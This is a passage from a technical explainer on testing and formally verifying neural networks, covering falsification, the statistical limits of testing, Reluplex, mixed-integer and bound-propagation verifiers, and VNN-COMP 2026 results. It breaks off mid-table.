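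Some evidence points the other way. In *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), tests that covered more of a network's "critical pathways" failed more often, and the correlation was significant for every network in the study. But fault localization looks for the parts of a network responsible for its failures, so this measure is better for locating known faults than for judging whether testing has been thorough. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues re-examined an earlier finding that coverage-driven tests uncover fewer defects than tests that follow the network's gradients (the slopes of its scores). They also found that retraining with the gradient-based method did not repair the defects that coverage-driven tests had uncovered. Coverage-driven tests may therefore be worth running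 for the errors they find, even if high coverage is no sign of safety. The debate continues in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), a critical review of a newer criterion that considers whole layers and the distribution of their values.

Generated inputs can also be invalid. A program that rotates a handwritten 6 far enough produces a 9, and a network that then outputs "9" is right, although the tool reports an error. Heavy artificial fog may hide the road completely, in which case no steering angle is correct and the car should stop. Other images could never come from a camera, so a failure on them has little bearing on driving. Someone has to remove these false alarms, so automatic generation saves less labour than intended. Strict filters may also reject strange scenes that do occur, such as a lorry carrying traffic lights.

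### Searching for a counterexample

When there is a written property, a program can search for an input that violates it, which is called falsification. The program first turns the property into a number that measures how close the network is to a violation. Property 3 for the ACAS Xu networks, for example, forbids "clear of conflict" from having the lowest score when an intruder is close and straight ahead. The number is then the margin m(x), which is the score for "clear of conflict" minus the lowest of the other four scores. The property holds at x if m(x) is positive and is violated if m(x) is negative.

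The search starts at a random point in the permitted ranges and calculates how m would change if each of the five inputs increased slightly. It takes a small step in the direction that lowers m fastest, moves any input that is now out of range back to the edge of its range, and repeats. If m stops falling while still positive, the search starts again elsewhere. For a complete vehicle in a simulator, where these rates of change are often unavailable, the program can instead vary the starting conditions and keep those that bring the two aircraft closest together.

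An empty search, unlike a counterexample, settles nothing, as a network with one input between 0 and 1 and three hidden neurons can show. Let its margin be

m(x) = 1 − 2,000,000 × [ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.500001) + ReLU(x − 0.500002)].

The margin is 1 almost everywhere, but it drops to −1 at x = 0.500001 and is negative over an interval one millionth wide. The function is flat outside the dip, so a search has no slope to follow. A million random tests would miss the violation 37% of the time. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce weights this extreme, but ruling them out requires examining the weights.

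The 3/n bound also does not apply when a directed search finds no failures, because it assumes that inputs arrive as they would in use, and a directed search chooses inputs to provoke failures. A million failed attempts to break a network therefore do not establish a failure rate, though they may persuade an engineer that the network is robust.

### What testing covers that proofs leave out

Testing has statistical limits, but it can cover more of the system than a proof about a network, which only relates the network's inputs to its outputs. A road test also includes the real cameras, dirt on the lenses, delays between components, the brakes and the behaviour of other drivers. In the Tempe crash, the software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions and delayed braking. A proof about the classifier alone would have missed both faults, while a track test with someone walking a bicycle across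 the road might have exposed them.

Testing also does not require a written property. Nobody can write down which pixel patterns count as pneumonia, but radiologists can label X-rays from another hospital, and a test on such X-rays exposed the pneumonia network's weakness. A passenger can report that a car did something frightening even if no requirement forbade it.

Test results can still be difficult to judge. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that checks a car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary, so analysts must reconstruct what would have happened without it. The study also shows that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when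 they try to be cautious, if logs record the monitor's failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers.

### From the limits of testing to proof

These limits are the basis of an argument for formal proof, which runs roughly as follows:

1. In some uses, a network may contribute to a catastrophe no more than about once in a billion hours.
2. A clean record of n hours supports a failure rate of about 3/n, and no lower.
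3. Developers cannot collect three billion representative hours before release, and every change to the network weakens the record they have.
4. Generated tests and directed searches find errors but set no limit on the errors they miss.
5. A proof covers every input in a stated set.

Developers of such networks should therefore prove properties of them as well as test them.

Whether the argument applies to a network depends on the failure rate people will accept. Littlewood and Strigini mention proposals for robotic surgery, where people fail frequently enough that a moderately dependable machine would often lower the risk. If a diagnostic network only has to miss fewer tumours than a radiologist does, a few thousand well-chosen cases may be enough to test it. The argument is much stronger for collision avoidance in aircraft.

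Developers usually make up for the shortage of road hours with simulation. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2020 that Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, 500 times what it had driven on roads at the time and more than the 8.8 billion in RAND's estimate. Simulated miles are as informative as real ones only if dangerous situations occur as often in the simulator as on the road and the simulated sensors fail in the same ways as real ones. Checking this precisely enough to support a very low failure rate would itself take a huge amount of real driving. Simulation is more convincing for specific questions. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers in each with its own software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

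Rare-event sampling reduces the number of simulator runs needed to find failures. In importance sampling, the tester draws situations x from a distribution g(x) in which dangerous ones are common, instead of the real distribution f(x), and corrects for this by weighting each failure by f(x)/g(x). Suppose a pedestrian steps out at very short range once in a million miles, and the car fails in one in a thousand of these encounters. Ordinary sampling would take a billion miles, on average, to produce one failure. A tester who simulates only these encounters needs about a thousand runs per failure, and multiplying the two rates gives one failure in a billion miles. The related cross-entropy method repeatedly adjusts g towards the situations in which failures have occurred.

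This reduction in testing depends on knowing f, here the one-in-a-million frequency, and on choosing a g that includes every important way to fail. Salako and Muhammad observe that such methods typically need validated simulation models or other detailed information. If the designers have overlooked a danger, their sampling distribution may omit it too. Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so they might not have sampled such crossings.

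Bayesian statisticians object to treating a clean record as the only evidence. An assessor always knows something about how a system was built, and this can reduce the number of miles required. In Zhao and colleagues' method, the assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than a design goal ε, and the calculation then uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with that belief. After n miles without a failure, confidence that the rate is no higher than p is

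θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

If θ = 0.9, the goal is to be a hundred times safer than human drivers, and p is the human death rate, then driving 69 million miles raises the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 0.893 / (0.893 + 0.047), or 95%. With θ = 0.1, reaching 95% takes 476 million miles, well above RAND's 275 million. Littlewood and Strigini similarly concluded that someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe in the million from the start.

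The Bayesian reply depends on what could justify a belief of 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it might rest on simple backup systems that avoid machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. They also list formal verification of the networks as a possible source. On this view, proof still has a role in the Bayesian calculation, as a reason for a higher θ.

The argument is weakest where it moves from what a proof covers to what safety requires. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof may contain a mistake, and that it applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world. The five premises support using proof alongside testing, but they don't show that the two together achieve a rate of one failure in a billion hours. A proof that a network always advises a turn within certain input ranges gives no failure rate.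 To get one, an assessor must use tests to estimate how often encounters fall outside those ranges and how often faulty sensors feed the network the wrong numbers.

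## How a verifier proves a property or finds a counterexample

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a network satisfies a property. It reports that the property holds, returns a counterexample, or stops without an answer.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) write in *Fast and Complete* that one can always trust its "yes". A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it declares every property either true or false. Neither quality implies the other. For example, a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound, because it never claims a proof, but it is not complete. Soundness matters more for safety because an unsound verifier may approve a network that fails, while an incomplete one may waste an engineer's time. Even a complete verifier can take longer to reach an answer than anyone will wait.

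Most verifiers express the property in terms of a single number, such as the margin m(x) that a falsification program tries to push below zero. The property holds if the minimum of m over the permitted inputs is positive. A verifier rarely needs to compute this minimum exactly, because a positive lower bound is enough to prove the property. If the minimum is 0.2, a lower bound of 0.1 proves the property, while a lower bound of −0.5 is valid but inconclusive.

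### Why exact answers are expensive

Each ReLU is either on, and passes its input through unchanged, or off, and returns zero. Once every ReLU is fixed in one state, the whole network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Finding the largest or smallest value of such a sum under linear conditions is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The number of combinations of states makes verification hard. Over a given input set, some ReLUs are always on and some are always off, but the n that can be either allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about a billion when n is 30.

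No known method always avoids going through the cases, and there is good reason to think that nobody will find one. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which decades of research have found none.

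Their argument turns one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to make every clause true by choosing true or false for each letter. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "not C" is 1 − C, and the clause "A or B or D" is

1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − D),

which equals 1 if at least one letter is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. An output neuron adds up the clauses. If there are m of them, the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input of zeros and ones makes the output m. A verifier that always answered quickly could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

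But a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, which the original proof failed to exclude. Katz and colleagues added a small piece of network that computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a tiny ε, and required its output to lie between 0 and ε, which they believed would force x close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that every x between 0 and 1 passes this test. They replaced the formula with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. They also repaired the other half of the proof, which had not ruled out counterexamples with too many digits to write down in a reasonable time. The theorem still holds, and the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

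The theorem concerns the worst case, so a particular network may be much easier to verify. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem can be solved in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) if the number of ReLUs is capped. Practical methods therefore try to settle as many ReLUs as possible without splitting on them.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

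Take a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

The property to prove, y ≤ 0.6, holds because the output is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. This is easy to see on a graph, but a function with 150,528 inputs can't be graphed, so a verifier has to work from the weights. The two hidden values are h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5).

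Interval arithmetic computes a lower and an upper bound for each value in the network, one step at a time. Since x lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The input to the second ReLU lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5. The upper bound on the output combines the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂, which gives y ≤ 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. This bound is correct, but it is too loose to prove y ≤ 0.6 because it combines h₁ = 1, which requires x = 1, with h₂ = 0, which requires x to be at most 0.5.

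A linear relaxation keeps some of the connection between x and the hidden values. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of the ReLU is then a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). Joining its two ends gives a triangle, and the relaxation allows any point inside it:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For the first neuron, l = −1 and u = 1, so h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2. For the second, h₂ is at least 0 and at least x − 0.5. Under these conditions, y is largest at x = 0.5, where h₁ can be 0.75 and h₂ can be 0, so y ≤ 0.75. This bound is tighter but still doesn't prove the property. The method is sound because the relaxation includes every real behaviour of the network, but incomplete because it also includes some impossible ones, such as h₁ = 0.75 at x = 0.5.

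Splitting the input range at x = 0 removes the impossible behaviours. If x is negative, both ReLUs are off and y = 0. If x is zero or positive, the first ReLU is on and h₁ = x. The second ReLU may still be on or off, but the relaxation now gives y ≤ x − 2 max(0, x − 0.5), which is at most 0.5. Both halves satisfy y ≤ 0.6, so the property is proved. The sign of x determines whether the first ReLU is on, so this input split also fixes that neuron's state.

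The stricter property y ≤ 0.4 is false for the same network. The relaxation reached its highest value at x = 0.5, so that input is a good candidate for a counterexample. The network returns 0.5 there, which is more than 0.4, so x = 0.5 is a counterexample. The same candidate was a false alarm for y ≤ 0.6, because the relaxation put the output at 0.75 while the network returns 0.5. A verifier should therefore run the network on a candidate before reporting it.

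This alternation of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole problem. If the bound does not prove the property and the verifier has found no counterexample, it splits the problem in two, bounds each part, and keeps splitting any part that is still undecided. It finishes when it has proved every part or found a counterexample in one. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), most modern verifiers follow this pattern and differ mainly in how they compute bounds and choose splits.

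### Reluplex

Reluplex is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. An SMT solver looks for values that meet every condition in a list, combining a search over true-or-false choices with a specialised procedure for a field such as arithmetic. To verify a network, an engineer gives the solver the network's equations and the negation of the property. If the solver finds values that satisfy both, they are a counterexample, and if it shows that none exist, the property holds.

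An ordinary SMT solver can represent a ReLU as a choice between two cases, but with n ReLUs it may have to work through all 2ⁿ combinations. Katz and colleagues instead developed Reluplex, which extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints, to handle ReLUs directly. Reluplex gives each hidden neuron two variables, one for the ReLU's input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to break the ReLU rule. It first corrects variables outside their permitted ranges, then pairs that break the rule.

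On the small network, a search for an output of at least 0.45 (a clear violation of y ≤ 0.4) might go like this:

1. All the values start at zero, except the second ReLU's input, which is −0.5. The output is too low, so the program raises h₁ to 0.45, and y becomes 0.45.
2. The first ReLU is now broken, because its input is 0 and its output 0.45. The program raises its input to 0.45, which makes x = 0.45 as well.
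3. The second ReLU's input becomes −0.05. Its output is still 0, as it should be.

Every condition holds, so x = 0.45 is a counterexample, and the program never had to split.

Proving the true property y ≤ 0.6 takes more work. When the program searches for an output of at least 0.6, each correction violates another constraint. Raising x to 0.6 turns on the second ReLU, which lowers the output to 0.4, and raising h₁ to compensate pushes x up again. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues let the program correct the same ReLU up to five times before splitting on it. With the first ReLU off, y cannot exceed 0. With it on, a second split gives either y = x with x at most 0.5, or y = 1 − x with x at least 0.5. The output stays below 0.6 in all three cases, which proves the property.

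Two additions reduce the number of splits. First, after a correction, the program recalculates the range of each variable from the equations, and a ReLU whose input can no longer change sign needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled the rest. Second, the program traces each contradiction to the split that caused it. If it has made eight nested splits and finds that the fifth caused the conflict, it undoes the sixth, seventh and eighth at once instead of trying their alternatives one by one. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) combined a similar search with a linear approximation of the whole network, so that fixing a few ReLUs could imply the states of others.

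### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, though most properties applied to only some networks. The hours below are totals for the runs that finished.

| Property | Networks | Proved | Counterexample | Timed out | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
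| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
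| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 10. Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

The program produced 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts in 171 attempts, and the finished runs took just over ten days of computing. That was a large step in 2017, when, according to Katz and colleagues, earlier tools could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The counterexamples revealed little about errors in the networks. Of the 36, 35 concerned property 2, which turned out to forbid acceptable behaviour. The other, for property 8, revealed a real conflict with the lookup table, but simulations had already pointed to it. The proofs were more valuable,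 because no number of simulations could have supplied them.

Each network has 300 ReLUs, which gives 2³⁰⁰ conceivable cases, but the search explored only a tiny part of them. The 41 successful proofs of property 1 needed about 1.5 million splits in total. The average depth of nested splits did not exceed 69 in any experiment.

Running time depended heavily on the size of the input set, because a larger set leaves more ReLUs that could be either active or inactive, and each of those can double the number of cases. Property 7 covers the full range of every input to its network, and the program neither proved it nor found a counterexample. In a separate test of local robustness around one point, a proof took six seconds for a radius of 0.01 and four hours for a radius of 0.1.

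Katz and colleagues also compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simpler tests of whether one output of a network could reach a given value. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 2 to 93 seconds each. Of the four SMT solvers, two solved none within four hours and the other two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs, solved three in a second each and timed out on the rest. The value was reachable in all eight tests, so the comparison measured how quickly the solvers find an example, not how quickly they prove that none exists.

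### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Researchers were already applying the method to ReLU networks in 2017, with Gurobi in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017) and for robustness in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). It suits such networks because a switch that must be 0 or 1 can record whether a ReLU is on. For a ReLU with input z and output h, where z lies between l and u, Sälzer and Lange describe an encoding that adds a leftover s and a switch a:

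z = h − s, h ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, h ≤ u(1 − a), s ≤ −l × a, with a either 0 or 1.

If a = 0, s must be 0 and h equals z, so the ReLU is on. If a = 1, h must be 0 and the ReLU is off. A solver such as Gurobi combines these conditions for every neuron with the input ranges and searches for the largest or smallest output.

The solver begins by letting each switch take any value from 0 to 1. In this encoding, that relaxation is exactly the triangle. For the small network, the solver again finds a maximum of 0.75 at x = 0.5, where the first switch has the value 0.25, which is neither on nor off. The solver therefore tries both 0 and 1 for that switch. With the switch at 1, y is at most 0, and with it at 0, y is at most 0.5. This is the same split on the sign of x, but the solver makes it without using the fact that its equations describe a network.

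The encoding depends on good values for l and u. Katz and colleagues used one very large constant M for every neuron in their comparison. With M = 1,000, the relaxation of the small network gives y ≤ 500.25 instead of 0.75, which is too loose to help a solver much until it has fixed the switches. Gurobi can tighten some constants itself, but the large M may still have hurt its performance, so its poor result in that comparison is weak evidence against the method. Sälzer and Lange note that suitable constants are guaranteed to exist only if every input has a limited range. Engineers nearly always set such limits, so this is seldom an obstacle.

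The developers of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, write that they still use mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, with ranges for each neuron from the bound propagation described next. Ladner and colleagues reproduce their description.

### Bounds that run on graphics processors

Linear programs are accurate but slow, and they are hard to run in parallel on graphics processors. Linear bound propagation is faster because it replaces the triangle with two straight lines that enclose each undecided ReLU. The upper line is the sloping top of the triangle, and the lower line is αz, which passes through the origin and can have any slope α from 0 to 1.

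The program works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound on y = h₁ − 2h₂, it replaces h₁, which has a positive weight, with its upper line, and h₂, which has a negative weight, with its lower line:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2α)x + 0.5 + α.

In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the replacement layer by layer until only the inputs are left. The resulting formula is easy to maximize, because each input with a positive coefficient goes to the top of its range and each input with a negative coefficient goes to the bottom. Almost all of the computation is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly. The same procedure gives the bounds l and u of each hidden neuron by treating that neuron as the output.

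Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a correct bound, but some bounds are tighter than others. In the small network, α = 0 gives y ≤ 1, no better than interval arithmetic, and α = 1 gives y ≤ 3. At α = 0.25 the x cancels out and the bound is 0.75, the same as the triangle's. Xu and colleagues adjust all the slopes by gradient steps, much as training adjusts weights. With the neurons' ranges held fixed, the best slopes can match the linear program's bound. The method can also give a tighter bound, because the slopes also tighten the ranges of the earlier neurons, which the linear program keeps fixed. On standard test problems, they measured a speed-up of about 30 times over a basic verifier built on linear programs.

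Splitting on neurons causes a difficulty that interval ranges hide. Suppose the verifier splits on the second neuron of the small network. In the half where it is on, h₂ = x − 0.5, and the formula becomes

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2(x − 0.5) = 1.5 − 1.5x.

If the program still lets x range from −1 to 1, it gets the bound y ≤ 3, which comes from x = −1. But that point is outside this half, where x is at least 0.5. With a single input, the program could shorten the range to exclude it. In a deep network, the inputs that turn a neuron on form a complicated region, so the program may not be able to exclude the others by shortening the range of any input.

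Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this with a standard device from optimisation, the Lagrange multiplier. In the half where x − 0.5 is never negative, adding β(x − 0.5) to an upper bound cannot make it wrong, as long as β is not negative either:

y ≤ 1.5 − 1.5x + β(x − 0.5).

At β = 1.5 the x cancels out and the bound drops from 3 to 0.75. Applying the same method to the first neuron shows that its input is at least 0.5, so the neuron is always on in this half. Then y = 1 − x, and β = 1 gives y ≤ 0.5, which proves the property in this half. The bound for the other half also reaches 0.5. As with α, every permitted β gives a correct bound, so the program can stop adjusting β at any point and remain sound.

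The multipliers also help rule out cases that cannot occur. The small network has two ReLUs and four on-off combinations, but the first cannot be off while the second is on, because x would have to be below 0 and above 0.5. A program that ignores these conditions calculates y = 1 − 2x, finds a bound of 3 and has no ReLU left to split, so it cannot rule out the case. Xu and colleagues pointed out that branch and bound with such a program is not complete, although earlier work had often assumed that it was. They called a linear program, only when necessary, to check whether a case was possible. With multipliers of β for x ≤ 0 and 2 + β for x ≥ 0.5, the bound becomes −β/2, which falls without limit as β grows. The program can then rule out the case, since no output could satisfy every such bound.

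Wang and colleagues reported that their verifier was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programs on a set of small-image classifiers. Much of the gain comes from using a graphics processor, which can bound a large batch of cases at once. The developers themselves measured both this speed-up, in 2021, and the 30-fold one, in 2020.

The order of the splits can matter as much as the quality of the bounds. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) concludes that the size of problem a verifier can handle depends on this order. One common rule estimates how much splitting each undecided neuron would improve the bound and splits the neuron with the highest estimate. Another rule needs more computation: it shortlists a few neurons, calculates the bounds after splitting each, and chooses the split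 that gives the best result. A verifier can also split input ranges instead. This works well for networks with five inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu, but Xu and colleagues note that it does not scale to images. Halving the range of one pixel among thousands usually changes the bound very little.

Some methods tighten the bounds so that fewer splits are necessary. The triangle treats each neuron separately, and as *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out, this discards the dependencies between neurons in the same layer. In the small network, h₂ is never less than h₁ − 0.5. Adding this condition to the triangles gives y ≤ 0.5 without any splits. Such a condition is called a cutting plane, because it rules out some impossible behaviours while keeping every real one. The α,β-CROWN team has added cutting planes to its optimised slopes and multipliers. *Clip-and-Verify*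 (2025) instead uses linear conditions to remove parts of the input set that are irrelevant to a case.

A verifier can also stop branch and bound early and report the bound it has reached so far. This makes it incomplete but still sound, which is often a reasonable trade-off for a large network.

### Exactly what a successful run establishes

A "proved" result from a sound verifier guarantees the property only for the network and input set it checked, and only in the arithmetic that the verifier assumes.

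A proof covers only the written property. The 42 proofs of property 3 show that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in those head-on encounters, but not that they advise turning in a sensible direction.

The proof also applies only to the weights that were verified. If the 2 in the small network became 0.5, the output at x = 1 would be 0.75, which violates y ≤ 0.6. A developer who retrains a network has to run the verifier again, even if the new network behaves almost identically in tests.

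A proof covers only the stated inputs. The small network satisfies y ≥ 0 for every x between −1 and 1, but at x = 1.5 its output is −0.5. Property 3 starts at 1,500 feet, so its proof does not apply to an intruder at 1,499 feet, even if the two encounters look the same to a pilot.

Soundness proofs for these methods usually treat weights and inputs as exact real numbers, but both the verifier and the aircraft's computer round them. Katz and colleagues guarded against rounding errors in Reluplex but acknowledged that these precautions did not guarantee soundness, so its 130 proofs depend on rounding errors not having changed the results.

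A timeout neither proves nor disproves a property. The four networks that timed out on property 1 may all satisfy it, like the 41 that passed, or at least one may violate it.

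## What verifiers could handle in 2026, and when their verdicts fail

In 2017, Reluplex needed more than ten days of computing for its queries about the ACAS Xu networks. Since 2020, developers have compared their verifiers every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which provides the best public record of what they can do. Repair tools have no comparable competition.

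### Rules and scoring

A query in VNN-COMP consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related queries. Researchers and companies propose benchmarks, and the entrants vote on them. The regular track in 2026 consisted of the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the entrants supported, which contained 3,373 queries in total. The organisers ran all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and each team chose between a machine with 64 virtual processors and one with a graphics processor.

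A correct verdict, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points. A wrong one loses 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" scores nothing. There is no bonus for speed. A tool that guesses correctly with probability p gains 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 15/16, or about 94%. The penalty therefore discourages wild guessing, but a tool that is wrong once in 20 answers can still gain points overall, even though that error rate would be far too high for approving an aircraft.

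The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool receives 100 points, which means a benchmark with 12 queries counts as much as one with 1,080.

### Results of the 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part. Ladner and colleagues report these results for six of them on the regular track:

| Tool | Score (of 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
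|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 queries, or 94%, but that rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and can't be assumed to hold for the questions an engineer might ask. One benchmark of easy queries supplies almost a third of the total, and without it the figure drops to 91%. Benchmark proposers also influence the difficulty. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and for some of them it removed queries that a basic version of its own method could prove. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that α,β-CROWN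 settled 2,575 queries the previous year, but comparing the totals doesn't measure progress because that competition had only 16 regular benchmarks.

Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 settled queries. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It combines methods published by other teams, such as optimised slopes and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver that the researchers describe as "maybe new". Its result is therefore better evidence of how quickly people can now build a competitive verifier than of progress in the underlying mathematics.

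SuperSimple is a minimal baseline tool. It looks for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries to prove the property with linear bounds. If that fails, it gives up without splitting the problem into cases. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so most violations in the competition were easy to find, while most proofs required branch and bound or tighter bounds.

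### ACAS Xu, nine years after Reluplex

Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the 116-second limit per query. They produced 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The queries include the 171 that Katz and colleagues tried in 2017. There are 15 more because the organisers apply properties 2, 3 and 4 to all 45 networks.

The five queries on which Reluplex timed out therefore have answers now. Four of them concerned property 1, which covers distant and much slower intruders. The first 45 entries in the competition's log appear to be property 1 on each network in turn, and all 45 record proofs. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each, not counting start-up, and just over a minute in total. Reluplex had spent 110 hours on 41 of them.

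Newer hardware accounts for some of this difference, but a graphics processor is not essential. The tool nnenum ran on ordinary processors and also proved 139 properties, though it missed three counterexamples.

ACAS Xu no longer separates the leading tools, so two researchers at George Mason University built a harder benchmark, Relusplitter, partly from ACAS Xu queries. Their program rewrites a network to compute exactly the same function with more ReLUs that can be either on or off. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 queries, while PyRAT settled 94. The difficulty of a proof depends on both the function and how the weights represent it.

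The competition has also begun to cover properties that compare several runs. VNN-LIB 2.0, the new version of its specification language, lets one property refer to two networks, or to the same network twice. Global robustness requires this because it compares pairs of nearby inputs. One new benchmark is called "monotonic ACAS Xu", which suggests that an output must always move in one direction as an input grows. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 of its queries.

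### The benchmarks closest to driving and medicine

One benchmark tests networks that recognise German road signs. For each query, a verifier must decide whether the network's answer stays the same when every pixel may change by up to a given amount, with five amounts from 1 to 15. Most of the networks' weights are either −1 or 1, which saves memory and energy, and two of the three networks classify over 95% of the German test images correctly. The winning tool found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 queries and left nine unresolved, and no tool proved for any query that the answer stays the same.

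High test accuracy evidently did not make these networks robust. The nine open queries may also be false, or the tools may be poorly suited to this type of network. A function that jumps from −1 to 1 has no slope to guide a search, and straight lines bound it only loosely.

Another benchmark uses a cut-down version of YOLO, a family of object detectors. The network takes a 52-by-52-pixel image and outputs 845 candidate boxes, each with a confidence score and a class. The property holds if at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence, however the pixels change within a fixed limit. The winner proved 66 of the 72 queries. Each proof guarantees that such changes to one particular image won't make the detector lose the object, but it doesn't rule out detections of objects that aren't there.

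No benchmark in the regular track involves medical images. The nearest, safeNLP, concerns text. Some of its queries involve recognising medical questions to which a chatbot could give harmful advice, and others involve recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The proposers took a sentence, generated misspelled and reworded versions, and used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box containing all these lists. The property requires a small classifier to give the right answer everywhere in the box.

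Both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 queries, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any actual sentence, so the 662 counterexamples do not show that users could trigger 662 mistakes. The proofs cover only the small classifier, not the much larger language model that produces its inputs, and a new rewording could fall outside the box.

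One benchmark lets users specify properties about what an image shows. Its proposers trained a generator, a network that produces a camera image of a vehicle ahead from five numbers: the distance to the vehicle and four that control the surroundings. They connected it to a second network that estimates the distance from the image. The combined network has only those five inputs, so a property can require the estimate to be close to the true distance throughout a range. The winner settled 20 of the 21 queries, with eight proofs and 12 counterexamples. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, which may not resemble what a real camera would record.

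### Large networks and easy properties

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify.

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs that may vary | Queries | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples | Unsettled or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text safety (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
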